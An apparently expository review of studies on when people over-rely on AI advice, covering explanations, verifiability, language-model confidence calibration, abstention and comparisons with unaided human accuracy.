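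The highlighted words reduced agreement with wrong suggestions on easy biographies. This benefit shrank as difficulty rose, and on the hardest biographies people who saw highlights agreed with wrong suggestions slightly more often. The model's coefficients imply that the benefit disappeared at a difficulty of about 0.5.

Suppose the program classifies a professor of surgery as a surgeon and highlights "patients" and "operation". A reader who can tell from the rest of the text that she is a professor will see that the program relied on the wrong words, but one who can't decide between the two may take those words as good reasons to choose surgeon. Zhang and colleagues think something like this happened, because people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to check the program against, but they did not test this explanation.

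The evidence that highlights stop helping on hard biographies is much weaker than the evidence that people miss more errors there. The benefit of highlights changed significantly with difficulty when measured by agreement with wrong suggestions (*p* = 0.039), but not when measured by accuracy (*p* = 0.118). The two measures can differ because someone can reject the program's wrong answer and choose another wrong one. The researchers also grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard and compared people's answers with those given without help. Highlights did not significantly change the effect of the advice in any group. The researchers had also expected highlights to make no difference on easy biographies, so that result needs replication.

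Zhang and colleagues warn against generalising from one task with one type of explanation. People also saw each suggestion before forming their own view, which may have made them more likely to accept it. The researchers left out 11 of the 30 biographies they first considered because most volunteers had made the same mistake as the program, so the study excluded errors of the kind people are least likely to catch.

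The experiment also leaves part of the premise untested, because its analysis covered only wrong suggestions. People missed more errors on harder biographies, but the results don't show whether they became worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

### Finding the way out of a maze

Explanations had the opposite effects in a task where they made checking easy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes five experiments in which 731 people tried to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the system's path to that exit highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so a person could catch the error by following the path.

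The first experiment used easy, medium and hard mazes of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 and 50 × 50 squares. Among people who saw only the suggestion, overreliance was higher on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the path made no clear difference on easy or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance on hard ones. In an unplanned analysis, highlighting also made people more accurate on hard mazes.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain these results as a trade-off between effort and the risk of a mistake. Accepting a suggestion takes almost no effort, but people may avoid a mistake if they solve the maze themselves or check the suggestion. On an easy maze, the highlighted path hardly helps because following it takes only a little less effort than solving the maze. On a hard maze, the path saves a lot of work, so people are more willing to check the suggestion, and they catch more errors.

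This account can be written as a simple rule. If the adviser's reliability is *r*, a correct answer is worth *v*, and the effort of checking costs the person the equivalent of *k*, then checking is worthwhile when

(1 − *r*) × *v* > *k*

assuming that a check always leads to the right answer. With an adviser that is right 80% of the time and a bonus of $0.01 per correct answer, checking is worthwhile only if the effort costs less than $0.002. With a bonus of $0.50, the limit rises to $0.10. Vasconcelos and colleagues compared these two bonuses in their fourth experiment and found that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger.

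The second experiment also varied how hard the path was to check. Some people got it as written directions ("left, up, right") instead of a highlighted line, so they had to trace each step themselves. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the line, and the written directions were no better than no explanation.

People also accepted less pay in exchange for explanations that saved them effort. In the fifth experiment, they chose between solving mazes with only a suggestion for 100 credits and solving them with an explanation for fewer credits. The program adjusted the smaller payment after each choice to find the amount that made the two options about equally attractive. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

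Overreliance fell to zero in one group of 15 people, who saw the rest of the path turn blue wherever it crossed a wall. This suggests that people reject advice they know is wrong. But the blue line appeared only when the advice was wrong, and a real system that could detect such a mistake would presumably not have made the suggestion.

Even the ordinary highlighted paths were unusually informative, because the path was visibly impossible whenever the suggestion was wrong, and only then. Real explanations can be faulty when the answer is right, or convincing when it is wrong. The mazes also had low stakes and some participants enjoyed solving them, so people may have been more willing to make the effort than they would be at work.

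### Why explanations helped in one experiment and not the other

The results for mazes and biographies are compatible because the two studies varied different kinds of difficulty. A larger maze is more complex, so finding the way out takes much longer, but following one marked path takes only a little longer. In a harder biography, the plausible answers are closer together, and highlighting a few words does little to show which one is right. The explanation therefore greatly reduces *k* in the rule above on a hard maze but hardly changes it on a hard biography.

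The explanations also differed. A path through a maze is evidence that the answer is right, while the highlighted words in a biography only show what influenced the program. To find out which difference mattered more, researchers could show people the same hard biographies with a link to each person's page on their employer's website. If people then caught most of the errors, the main obstacle before would have been the information missing from the highlights, not the difficulty of the decision.

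In both studies, when advice came without explanations, people accepted more wrong suggestions on harder tasks. This supports the third premise for complexity as well as for decision difficulty. But people can catch more errors on a complex task when the advice comes with something that makes it easy to check, so the premise may not hold in that case.

### Whether most advice can be checked

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally, in *In Search of Verifiability*, that explanations help people decide only to the extent that they make the recommendation possible to verify. They compare the maze to a type of problem in computer science, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding such a colouring can take an enormous amount of work, but checking a proposed one only requires looking at each connection.

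Advice that is usually wrong can still help people who can reliably check it. In one example, a person who is right 80% of the time gets advice that is right only 10% of the time, but can always tell when it is right. They use the right advice and solve the remaining problems alone, which raises their accuracy to 82%. Someone who is right 50% of the time alone would reach 55%.

To support their claim, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. They look for complementarity, where a person and an adviser together do better than either does alone. They judge that the explanations let people verify the advice in five of the 29, and all five showed complementarity. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed none. The remaining three showed it, but people in those experiments did just as well with only recommendations and confidence scores.

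This pattern fits Fok and Weld's theory, but the evidence is less independent than it looks because they decided which explanations allowed verification when they could already see which ones had helped. A stronger test would be to rate the explanations before anyone knows the results, for example by timing how long people take to check answers with each one.

They also claim that advice on most tasks is hard to verify, whatever the explanation. The list is weak evidence for this, because it covers tasks that researchers chose to study rather than a fair sample of the decisions people make. In 18 of the 24 cases without verification, the explanation showed which features had influenced the system, and a different explanation might have worked better. For example, a system that estimates the price of a flat could show recent sales of similar flats nearby instead of how much weight it gave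 to the number of rooms.

Other entries in the list suggest that the type of explanation matters as well as the task. Fok and Weld judge that in two experiments with multiple-choice questions about long texts, people could not verify the answers when they read a fixed argument, but could when they were able to question the system.

Some advice is impossible to verify when the decision has to be made. For example, no explanation can establish whether a defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld acknowledge that most other tasks lie between predicting reoffending and solving a maze. Some allow only a partial check. If the suggested path goes through a wall, the explanation is wrong, but the suggested exit may still be right. Advice about the nearest of several exits is harder to check than advice about any way out, because a valid path does not show that every other path is longer. Advice about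 the fastest trip within a budget is hard to check for the same reason.

The same type of explanation can be useful for one question and misleading for another. Readers can confirm where Albert Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, but they cannot tell whether a film review is positive from highlighted praise alone, because the reviewer may go on to condemn the film.

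People may not check advice even when checking is easy. The medical students in the prescribing experiment followed about two-thirds of the false alerts, even though they could have checked each one by looking up a single medicine. The main problem there was that the students did not check, which a better explanation may not fix.

### Convincing explanations from language models

A language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested how well people judge such arguments. Eighty people each decided whether 20 claims, written by other people to be hard to judge, were true or false. Some participants read an explanation by GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, which was right about 78% of the claims. Others read passages from Wikipedia, arguments by the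 model for both sides, or the passages and the explanation together.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the model's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| The model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The model's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and the model's explanation | 87% | 43% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had no help. Reading the passages was safer but took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with 1 minute for the explanation. Adding the explanation to the passages seemed to make people worse at judging the claims that the model got wrong, though with only 16 people in each group, this difference was not statistically significant.

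The first row of the table suggests that the model tended to make errors on claims that people also found harder. Without help, people got 61% of the claims right when the model was right, but only 49% when it was wrong, which is no better than guessing. If this pattern is general, people will be least able to catch an adviser's errors where it makes the most of them. But the experiment used only claims that were meant to be hard, so it can't show how well people catch errors on easy ones.

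When people did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim about the judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave facts that supported the claim. Careful readers can notice a contradiction without knowing the subject, but this check fails when a wrong explanation is consistent, as a capable model's may well be.

Compared with the one-sided explanation, arguments for both sides raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points when the model was wrong but lowered it by 14 points when the model was right. With effects of that size, arguments for both sides improve overall accuracy only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. This model was right more often than that, so people did better overall with the one-sided explanation, even though it led them to accept more wrong answers.

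Palod and colleagues tested a similar idea in their entrance-exam experiment with DeepSeek R1, which writes a long chain of reasoning before answering. Participants saw the model's answer alone or with one of four additions. The gap in the last column measures how well participants told right answers from wrong ones.

| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (percentage points) |
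|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74% | 58% | 16 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 21 |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 21 |

The full reasoning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as the arguments for and against did. It made people accept more right answers without making them accept more wrong ones. Palod and colleagues' figures therefore don't support their conclusion that only the arguments helped. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so the drop in accepted wrong answers from 54% to 47% could easily be due to chance. The results do suggest that explanations can help people who couldn't solve a problem themselves, but even with the best explanations, people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

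Finding an explanation helpful was a poor sign that the answer was right. When people said that the model's full reasoning had helped them understand its answer, they accepted 87% of the answers, but only 56% of their judgments were correct. When they said it had not helped, they accepted 36% of the answers and 67% of their judgments were correct, so their confusion may have been a useful sign that an answer was wrong.

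Seeing the evidence may help people catch wrong advice more than further argument from the model does. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. A fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), showed participants the evidence documents directly. Explanations did not increase overreliance, and participants often used the documents to spot persuasive but misleading explanations. Si and colleagues got a less hopeful result when they combined passages with explanations. The difference may be partly due to how the evidence was displayed, but the two studies also used different models and claims.

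A more accurate model's errors are not necessarily easier to catch. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how well raters could tell right answers from wrong ones after reading the working of seven models on maths and factual questions. Raters tended to do among their worst with the most accurate models, mainly because they missed more of those models' wrong answers. Rewriting the working in a clearer style did not consistently help. Adding new information, such as where the model's other attempts at a maths problem disagreed, helped a little. This fits Fok and Weld's view that an explanation has to give people something to check.

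The raters in the main comparison were language models, however, and their judgements agreed only moderately with people's. In a small test, 19 undergraduates judged 84% of maths answers correctly without seeing the working and 81% with it. They could evidently judge most of these answers unaided, so the test is weak evidence about people who have no idea of the answer.

Even if people miss a larger share of a better model's errors, they may still follow wrong advice less often. Suppose the share of a model's advice that is correct rises from 80% to 95%, while the share of its wrong advice that people follow doubles from 40% to 80%. People would then follow wrong advice in 4% of decisions instead of 8%.

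## Whether the adviser's stated confidence gives warning

People who cannot check an answer could still protect themselves if the adviser expressed doubt whenever it was likely to be wrong. The fourth premise is that the adviser's confidence does not fall enough on hard tasks to warn them. Such a warning matters more because receiving advice can remove people's own doubts, as it did with the questions about films. To test the premise, researchers usually prompt a language model to give the probability that its answer is right, then compare that probability with its accuracy.

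### How to measure calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. When a well-calibrated adviser states 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time. Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, so a negative figure means underconfidence.

A second measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers by their stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

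ECE = Σ (*n*_m / *N*) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

where *n*_m is the number of answers in group *m* and *N* is the total. The vertical bars mean that a gap counts the same in either direction. Suppose an adviser gives ten answers, five with 90% confidence and five with 50%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | +10 points |
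| 50% | 5 | 3 | 60% | −10 points |
| 70% on average | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0 |

Its overconfidence is zero because the two errors cancel out. Its ECE is (5/10 × 10) + (5/10 × 10), or 10 percentage points.

An adviser can have an ECE of zero and still be overconfident on hard questions. Suppose a different adviser states 70% confidence in all ten answers and gets seven right, so both measures are zero. If it got all five easy questions right but only two of the five hard ones, its accuracy on the hard questions was 40%, 30 points below its stated confidence. ECE doesn't detect this because it groups answers by confidence, not by difficulty.

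This adviser's confidence also doesn't help a user decide which answers to check, since it is the same for all of them. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, therefore also report the AUROC, the measure used for the sepsis model. Here it measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Confidence on easy and hard questions

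In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to state their confidence on six sets of questions. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, were made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Meta. Four sets covered true-or-false trivia, school science, reading comprehension and logic puzzles from the US law school admission test. In the fifth, models judged whether answers supplied by the researchers were correct, and the sixth was a new set called LifeEval.

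Across all six sets, the models were overconfident by 9 points, with an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. They were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they got 58.6% right, and on judging the supplied answers. On the science and reading questions, which were easy for them, every model except the smallest was underconfident. This pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones is called the hard-easy effect.

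These sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so any of the three could explain the pattern. Michael and colleagues also kept only the questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which left 86 of the 230 logic puzzles. They also dropped 54 responses in which a model had hedged with words such as "maybe", although a user might have found the hedging a helpful warning.

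LifeEval avoids the first problem by varying the difficulty while keeping the question the same. The model is given a person's sex and current age, and guesses their age at death. It also gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A guess about an 80-year-old man is very likely to be within 20 years, whereas a guess about a newborn is unlikely to be within one. LifeEval compares the model's stated confidence with the true probability, which US life tables give for any guess.

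| Required accuracy of the guess | Average stated confidence | True probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year (hardest) | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 points |
| Within 20 years (easiest) | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points |

Between the easiest and hardest questions, the true probability of a correct answer fell by 82 percentage points, but stated confidence fell by only 46. Even so, a stated confidence of 34% is a clear warning that the guess is probably wrong, although it understates the chance of error. Overconfidence on hard questions therefore supports the fourth premise only if stated confidence stays high enough for people to accept the answer.

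Whether the adviser's stated confidence gave warning depended on the model. Five of the 11 were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Michael and colleagues call the other six "chat models".

| LifeEval results | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average true probability of the guesses | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
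| ECE | 3.7 points | 15.0 points |
| Correlation between confidence and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Hard-easy slope | 0.168 | 0.732 |

The slope in the last row measures how fast overconfidence grows with difficulty, which Michael and colleagues define as 1 minus the probability of success with the best possible guess. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as accuracy, and a slope close to 1 means it hardly falls at all. When the best possible chance of success drops by 50 percentage points, overconfidence grows by about 8 points in the average reasoning model and 37 points in the average chat model. The two groups' guesses were almost equally good, so the groups differed mainly in how well they judged their own guesses.

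Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and an average confidence of 80%, so its confidence gave almost no warning. Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning model, was underconfident by 4 points on average, but its slope of 0.327 implies that it was overconfident by about 11 points on questions where even the best guess had only a 10% chance of being right.

The results do not show that reasoning itself improves calibration. The reasoning models were also newer or larger than several of the chat models, and the researchers asked both groups to work step by step on LifeEval. The groups also overlapped, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a chat model, having a lower slope (0.192) than Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning model.

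LifeEval is also an unusual hard task. It is hard because the outcome is uncertain, and that uncertainty is obvious from the question, since guessing within one year is harder than guessing within 20. When a rare disease looks like a common one, there is no such clue that the diagnosis is hard. Models may therefore express even less doubt on hard diagnoses than they did on LifeEval, though Michael and colleagues did not test this. They also note that the models may have seen the life tables in training.

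### Why confidence falls more slowly than accuracy

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people, too, are more overconfident on harder tasks and become underconfident on easier ones. Michael and colleagues favour a simple explanation that applies equally to software. If confidence is only a noisy guide to accuracy, it will change less than accuracy does as difficulty changes.

Suppose half of an adviser's questions are easy and half are hard, and it gets 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones right. It correctly identifies whether a question is easy or hard 75% of the time. A quarter of the questions it classes as hard are therefore easy, and it gets 57.5% of the questions in that group right. It gets 82.5% of the questions it classes as easy right. If it states exactly these two figures as its confidence for the two groups, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero.

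On the questions that really are hard, however, the adviser's average confidence is 64% and its accuracy is 45%, so it is overconfident by 19 points even though it has no incentive to overstate its confidence. On the easy ones, its average confidence is 76% and its accuracy is 95%, so it is underconfident by the same amount. If it could correctly classify 95% of questions as hard or easy, both gaps would shrink to about 5 points. The LifeEval results fit this account, since the reasoning models' confidence tracked the true probability much more closely and their hard-easy effect was much smaller.

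Whatever the cause, the adviser's stated confidence is too high on hard questions, which is a problem for anyone deciding whether to accept an answer. But the remedy depends on the cause. Lowering every confidence figure by the same amount would make this adviser less overconfident on hard questions and even more underconfident on easy ones, so it needs a better way to tell hard questions from easy ones.

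Noise does not fully explain the 9 points of overconfidence across the six sets, since average confidence and average accuracy are both 70% in the invented example. Michael and colleagues suggest that their questions were hard enough to produce some overall overconfidence, and that a model can lack relevant knowledge without any sign of the gap. Training on human feedback may add to the overconfidence if people prefer confident answers.

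Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, offer some support for this last idea. They compared six models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. On multiple-choice questions, this training raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points but raised ECE by 13.1 points. They measured confidence from the probabilities the models gave each answer, not from what the models stated. The comparison covers all of this training, so it can't show how much of the rise in ECE came from people's preferences.

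### Training models to express more doubt

Developers can reward a model for accurate confidence as well as for correct answers. Wang and colleagues studied several such methods, one of which uses the reward

*R* = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²

where *z* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence. A wrong answer with 90% confidence scores −0.81, while a wrong answer with 20% confidence scores only −0.04. For any given chance of being right, the model earns the highest average reward by stating that chance.

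The method worked less well than this suggests. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with this reward and compared its results on two sets of maths problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. This gap supports the fourth premise more clearly than LifeEval does.

The cause was how the model stated confidence before this training. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B and two other small models stated less than 50% confidence in fewer than 5% of their answers. A model trained by trial and error learns only from the answers it produces, so if it almost never states 20% confidence, it is almost never rewarded for doing so when 20% would be right. Training lowered the model's expected calibration error (ECE) but did not make it better at giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

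Their remedy is to first train the model to express a wider range of confidence. The model answers each training question 50 times. The researchers set each answer's target confidence halfway between the percentage of the 50 that were correct and that answer's own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 20 of the 50 were correct, the target is 70% for each correct answer and 20% for each wrong one. Across all 50 answers, these targets average 40%, the model's success rate on the question. The researchers then train the model on equal numbers of answers at each target, so that low confidence is no longer rare.

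Adding this stage reduced ECE for all five reward methods tested. For the method above, it fell from 14 points to 9 on maths and from 31 to 18 on general questions, which the training had not covered. With the other four methods, the error on general questions was still 17 to 19 points. Since the models answered only about 45% of those questions correctly, errors of this size could easily mislead someone deciding which answers to check.

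The experiments used small models and questions with known answers. Larger models might learn better calibration, but training them still requires a way to check whether each answer was right. This is easy for a maths problem and much harder for advice on whether to see a doctor.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

A model's stated confidence also depends on whether an answer appears to be its own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed six open models a question with an answer already filled in, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message. The models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, depending on how the researchers measured confidence.

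This bias makes a model's reassurance less informative. A user who asks "Are you sure?" may get a high confidence figure partly because the model is assessing its own earlier reply. This may seem surprising, since language models often agree too readily with their users.

The researchers suggest presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it, which anyone can do by pasting it into a new conversation. This reduced ECE in nearly every comparison, but the confidence figures were still far from consistent. Each question had four options, only one of them correct, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. Across the three ways of measuring confidence, the average total ranged from about 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's.

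The researchers filled in every option in turn, including ones the model would not have chosen. The totals therefore show how inconsistent the figures are, but not how overconfident the models are in the answers they would normally give. The same bias appeared on maths problems and on factual questions without listed options. The researchers did not compare easy and hard questions, so their results don't show whether the suggestion helps most where, according to the fourth premise, a warning is missing.

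### Declining to answer

An adviser can give a stronger warning by declining to answer. Older models avoided answering hard questions barely more often than easy ones, but newer work suggests models can use an internal measure of confidence to decide when to decline.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each. The model had to choose an answer, and the researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the options. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

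| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to answer | 63.7% | 36.3% | – |
| Could abstain | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% |

GPT-4o abstained more often when its earlier confidence had been low. Once the researchers accounted for confidence, question difficulty did little more to predict whether it would abstain. Abstaining reduced wrong answers by about 23 per 100 questions, but it also reduced right answers by 34. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. If the model would otherwise have given the same answers as before, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined.

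GPT-4o's internal confidence was a better warning than this. Its AUROC was 0.90, so it usually separated right answers from wrong ones. The model's decisions to abstain followed it only loosely, with the chance of abstaining changing gradually around a confidence of 77%. The instructions may also have made the model too cautious, because they warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

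To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of another model, Google's Gemma 3 27B, while it was answering. They first measured how its activity differed between confident and unconfident answers, then added or subtracted that difference. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed towards low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so again a large change in abstention made little difference to how reliable its answers were.

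How often a model abstains also depends on the model and on how its instructions are worded. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of questions, too few for the researchers to analyse. In a later experiment, they told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. With the original wording, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%, so they tried 20 rewordings. With 13 of them, it abstained more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. A user therefore can't assume that a model is confident just because it answers.

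Users also do not see the internal measure. When Kumaran and colleagues separately asked the models to rate their confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", the ratings were worse than the internal measure at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also had to rescale GPT-4o's raw internal probabilities using another 1,000 questions with known answers, which an ordinary user could not do.

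### What developers ask of their models

Both Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how their models should behave when unsure. Anthropic trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and values it wants them to have. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. The document also rules out deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people, so Claude could not comply by hedging everything.

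A model could follow the guidance to report its confidence honestly and still mislead people. If it is 90% confident and says so, it may still be right only 60% of the time. The constitution's standard of calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning partly covers this problem.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors, along with giving users the information they need to make their own decisions. OpenAI has since published a newer version, whose wording may differ. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, summarises the February 2025 version and lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, the kind of rule that other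 instructions or context can most easily override.

Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. An unofficial summary, hugobowne's *Claude's Constitution*, refers to Anthropic's Constitutional Adherence evaluation, which includes calibration as part of honesty.

Independent experiments give only indirect evidence of compliance. The three Claude models that Michael and colleagues tested had hard-easy slopes from 0.180 to 0.996, but all three came out before Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026. OpenAI's o3 had a slope of 0.189, and its older GPT-4o had a slope of 0.604. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the newer GPT-5.2, it was 8 to 22 points more confident in an answer that appeared to be its own than in the same answer from a user. That is hard to reconcile with well-calibrated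 confidence, since the answer's chance of being right does not depend on who gave it.

These experiments also asked for a confidence rating, but people who ask a chatbot about a symptom usually don't ask for one. A more direct test of compliance would sort questions by difficulty in advance, let the model answer in its usual style, and ask readers how sure each answer sounds. If answers to the hard questions sounded almost as sure as answers to the easy ones but were wrong much more often, the model would not be giving the warning that both companies say they want.

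## Whether following the advice still beats deciding alone

Someone could accept all four premises and still do better by following the advice, because people also make more mistakes on hard tasks. If an adviser's accuracy drops from 95% to 60%, whether to follow its advice still depends on how accurate the person would be alone on the same tasks.

Let *q* be the share of tasks that the person gets right alone. If all errors are equally bad, always following the advice beats deciding alone when the adviser's reliability *r* on those tasks is greater than *q*. The table compares two invented people who use the same adviser. Both get 90% of easy tasks right on their own.

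| | Adviser | Person alone | Gain from always following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks, either person | 95% | 90% | +5 points |
| Hard tasks, first person | 60% | 45% | +15 points |
| Hard tasks, second person | 60% | 75% | −15 points |

The first person gains more from the advice on hard tasks than on easy ones, even though the advice is wrong eight times as often, because the adviser's accuracy falls by 35 points and the first person's falls by 45. The second person's accuracy falls by only 15 points, so their small gain from the advice becomes a loss. Difficulty weakens the case for following advice only when the adviser's accuracy falls more than the person's.

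The rule is hard to apply because few people know their own *q*. Most don't keep a record of how their decisions turned out, and the hard-easy effect suggests they will overestimate their accuracy on hard tasks. Someone who is right 45% of the time but believes the figure is 75% will reject advice that would have helped.

The rule also works better for narrow groups of tasks than for "hard tasks" as a whole. Suppose the first person has relevant experience for half of the hard tasks, and gets 70% of those and 20% of the others right, which still averages 45%. If the adviser is right 60% of the time on both halves, the person gets 65% of the tasks right by following it only on the unfamiliar half, and 60% by always following it.

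### When some errors cost more

Accuracy is the wrong measure if the adviser and the person make errors of different kinds. If the adviser's errors cost *L*_a on average and the person's cost *L*_p, following is better when

(1 − *r*) × *L*_a < (1 − *q*) × *L*_p

On 100 hard tasks, the adviser makes 40 errors, the first person makes 55, and the second person makes 25. Following the advice is better for the first person unless the adviser's average error does more than 1.375 times as much harm as theirs. It is better for the second person only if the adviser's average error does less than 0.625 times as much harm as theirs.

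Suppose that missing a serious illness does 10 units of harm and ordering an unnecessary test does 1. The adviser's 40 errors are 10 missed illnesses and 30 unnecessary tests, which do 130 units of harm in total. A cautious person who misses 5 illnesses and orders 50 unnecessary tests makes more errors, 55, but does less harm, 100 units.

Deciding alone may also be the wrong comparison. A patient who doubts a chatbot's advice about a stomach pain can usually ask a doctor, so the chatbot's accuracy should be compared with the doctor's, allowing for the cost and delay of an appointment.

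### Formulas and clinicians

The longest-running evidence for following advice comes from research on clinical and statistical prediction. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' own predictions with those from statistical formulas. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface to his book, in which he wrote that later studies overwhelmingly agreed with the few available in 1954. He cited a meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues (2000) of 136 studies from many fields, which found clinicians more accurate in no more than 5% of them.

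Some of the other 95% of studies were ties, not wins for the formulas. The formulas' average advantage may also be modest. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) drew on 67 studies from 56 years of research on predictions by mental health practitioners, and found statistical methods only somewhat more accurate.

A formula that is only modestly more accurate than a clinician can still be worth following. Predictions about people are hard because the outcome is uncertain, so both the formula and the clinician make many errors. A clinic that rejected a formula because it was often wrong would usually have replaced it with judgements that were wrong at least as often.

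But a formula of this kind predicts one outcome, and its designers can test it on past cases whose outcomes they know. A clinic can therefore estimate *r* for its own patients. Someone who asks a chatbot an unusual question has no such record. The totals also don't separate easy cases from hard ones, so they don't show whether the formulas kept their lead on the hardest cases.

The results are less favourable for diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) compared clinical judgement with rules that estimate whether a patient has a particular disease, and concluded that the rules were rarely superior. No rule in any of the comparisons both missed a smaller share of diagnoses and cleared more patients of the disease than clinicians did. The choice between the rule and the clinician therefore usually depended on which kind of error is worse.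 The review did not compare how well clinicians diagnosed with and without a rule.

### Difficult published cases

Recent AI systems reportedly have much larger leads on cases that are hard for doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), by Microsoft's AI team, used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers turned each case into a series of steps in which a doctor or a program asks questions, orders tests and eventually commits to a diagnosis. This is more realistic than a written case that gives all the relevant facts at the start.

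Microsoft's system makes a language model act as a panel of doctors who propose possible diagnoses and choose tests. With OpenAI's o3 as the model, it diagnosed 80% of cases correctly, compared with an average of 20% for generalist doctors, and its tests cost 20% less than theirs. By the comparison rule, generalists who always followed this system on such cases would raise their accuracy by an average of 60 percentage points.

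The doctors had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, which they would normally use on a puzzling case, so 20% is too low an estimate of *q* for a doctor at work. Many generalists would also refer such a patient to a specialist. Still, outside help would have to quadruple the doctors' accuracy to close the gap.

The choice of cases also limits the result. Medical journals publish cases because they are instructive, and the patients have serious, unusual conditions. A system that does well on these cases might still suggest rare diseases too often to patients with ordinary complaints, and testing it on these cases wouldn't show that.

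*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) describes an earlier test on cases from the same journal. OpenAI's o1-preview, now obsolete, listed possible diagnoses for each patient. The list included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases, but the first suggestion was correct in only 52%. A doctor who followed the advice by accepting the first suggestion would be wrong almost half the time, but one who investigated the whole list would usually consider the correct diagnosis.

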